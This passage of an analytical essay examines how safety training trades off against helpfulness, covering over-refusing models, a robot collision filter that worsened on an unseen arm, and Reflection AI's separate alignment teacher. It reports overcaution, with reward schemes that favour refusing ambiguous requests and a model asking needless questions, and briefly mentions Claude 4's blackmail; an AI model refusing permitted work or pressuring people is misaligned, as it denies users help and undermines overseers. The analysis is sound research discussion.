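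The same models did better than helpful-only models on tests in which one response looks good but fails to do what the user asked. However, they chose the better response in only 18% of easy pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Tanwar and Atanasova interpret the first result as greater resistance to misleading answers. A simpler explanation, which would also account for the second result, is that the models had learned to prefer whichever response looked less helpful.

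Training on both goals avoided that extreme but lost some of what the specialised models had learned. On average, the mixed models got 62% of the safety test items right that at least one specialised model got right. The figure was 87% for refusing offensive requests but only 43% for refusing dangerous ones. On the helpfulness tests, the mixed models scored almost the same as the helpful-only models, so helpfulness seems to have dominated the joint training, much as task A does in the first table.

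A habit that is useful on one task can also spread to tasks where it is unhelpful. Reflection AI trained a model on tasks where it had to ask a simulated customer for missing information. The model then began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. The company had to add penalties for needless questions, and for asking for clarification or refusing when the model should have answered.

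Ordinary training can also damage safety. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) fine-tuned three models with 1 to 2.6 billion parameters on healthcare, legal or financial data. The 216 training runs included several attempts to preserve safety. Among models with earlier safety training, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of harmful requests answered by only 3.3 percentage points on average. The largest rise was 10.3 points, for Gemma-2-2B after healthcare training. Gemma's truthfulness score fell by about six points after training on healthcare or financial data, while Llama-3.2-1B's rose by about two after training on legal or financial data.

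These losses are milder than the literature on fragile safety training might suggest. An earlier version of the scoring made them look like a safety collapse because it searched each response for phrases such as "I can't" but missed those with a curly apostrophe. This error inflated Llama's measured rate of harmful answers several times over.

None of the attempts to preserve safety reduced harmful answers in these models. Mixing in examples from a well-known set of human preferences increased harmful answers by 9.6 points on average, and by as much as 45 points in single cases. But in Yi's experiment, mixing in 100 safety examples worked well when only 5% of the customer's data was harmful. Yi's examples paired harmful prompts with safe responses. Paramkusham's were the responses that people had preferred out of two, which could include helpful answers to ordinary questions and the less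 bad of two poor ones, so examples labeled "safety data" evidently don't always teach refusal.

Successful training can cause losses too, such as the three significant regressions in OpenAI's experiment with good traits.

### A safety filter on an unfamiliar robot

In one robotics study, a new robot did worse with safety training carried over from other robots than with no safety training at all. In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a filter that checks each movement a robot's planner proposes and substitutes its own if it predicts a collision. They trained the filter on four of five simulated two-armed robots and tested it on the fifth, leaving out each robot in turn.

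The filter reduced the average share of attempts with a collision from 64.1% to 49.8% on robots it was not trained on. Filters trained on a single robot reduced it only to 54.4% on other robots, so variety in training probably helped. Results differed a lot between robots, and on one, Piper, the full filter raised the share from 51.6% to 56.0%.

The hardest test was the Franka-Panda, which has seven joints per arm, while the other robots have six. The researchers also tested reduced filters, some without the distance and direction from each part of the arm to nearby objects, and some without details such as each part's speed.

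| Filter, with Franka-Panda left out of training | Attempts with a collision |
|---|---|
| No filter | 66.0% |
| Full filter | 60.4% |
| Without motion details | 66.4% |
| Without distances and directions | 79.2% |
| Without either | 76.0% |

Each figure comes from 250 attempts, so the difference between 66.0% and 66.4% is a single collision. The increases to 76.0% and 79.2% are harder to dismiss. Yet every reduced filter did better than no filter on average across the five unfamiliar robots, so a developer who looked only at that average would have approved a filter that made the Franka-Panda collide more often.

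The filter's task resembles a language model's decision about whether to withhold a tool call, because in both cases a wrong intervention can be worse than none. Which movements are safe depends on the shape of the arm, so a filter without the right information about the new arm can override a planner that would have done better.

### Reflection's separate safety teacher

Reflection AI tried to avoid some of this competition by training different skills in two models that started from the same checkpoint. The agentic teacher learned coding, mathematics and other long tasks through a very large amount of reinforcement learning. The alignment teacher learned safety, accuracy, instruction following and helpfulness. The company then trained a third model, the student, to combine their skills.

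Safety made up 5% of the alignment teacher's reinforcement learning. The company mixed different kinds of tasks, including single requests, longer conversations, jailbreaks and dangerous tool calls. One task in six was harmless. The teacher earned reward for answering harmless requests and for refusing harmful ones or steering towards something safe. A grader had the context it needed for each kind of task, such as the intent behind a jailbreak. The company dropped tasks that the model already handled reliably.

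Including tool calls addresses the gap in coverage that Kutasov and colleagues blamed for Claude 4's blackmail. Including harmless requests prevents a model from earning full marks by refusing everything, but a model that refused everything would still pass five-sixths of the safety tasks, compared with one-sixth for a model that answered every request. When a request is ambiguous, refusing has the higher expected score unless the request looks at least five times as typical of the harmless tasks as of the harmful ones.

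The results are consistent with that incentive, although other parts of the training penalised unwarranted refusals. During reinforcement learning, the teacher's score for refusing harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, and its score for answering harmless ones fell by 10.5%. Combining the teachers then lowered the first score by 4.4% and raised the second by 9.9%. If these later changes are measured from the scores at the end of reinforcement learning, the final model scored about 3.5% higher on refusing harmful requests than before reinforcement learning, and about 1.6% lower on answering harmless ones. In the company's conversational tests, Beam handled 88.9% of harmful requests safely and answered 81.5% of harmless ones.

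Training separate teachers completely prevents conflicts between their reward updates, because rewards for finishing a coding job never update the alignment teacher and rewards for refusing never update the agentic one. Each team can also test and correct its own model without affecting the other team's.

But the student still has to fit both sets of behaviour into one set of parameters. It generates its own responses, and at every word it learns to match the probabilities that one of the teachers would assign. The alignment teacher supervises all the safety and conversation tasks, and the agentic teacher all the coding, terminal and search tasks. For some tool-use tasks, the teacher is chosen at random, with a 40% chance that it is the alignment teacher. Updates from the two teachers can therefore conflict at this stage, and the company doesn't describe any projection to prevent this.

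Under this division, the student never learns from the alignment teacher during ordinary coding work, so its caution there has to carry over from the safety tasks. Reflection AI worried that the student might switch between its teachers' habits depending on what a prompt looked like, which it calls "split-braining". It tested this by placing hard reasoning problems inside casual conversations, and found no significant loss of reasoning ability. But models sometimes ignored small changes to the prompt, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger cues before they behaved like the alignment teacher.

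Those tests checked whether skill survives in conversation. The opposite case matters more for the bank, because an improper transfer may turn up halfway through a long, otherwise routine job, in a prompt that looks much more like the agentic teacher's work than like a safety task.
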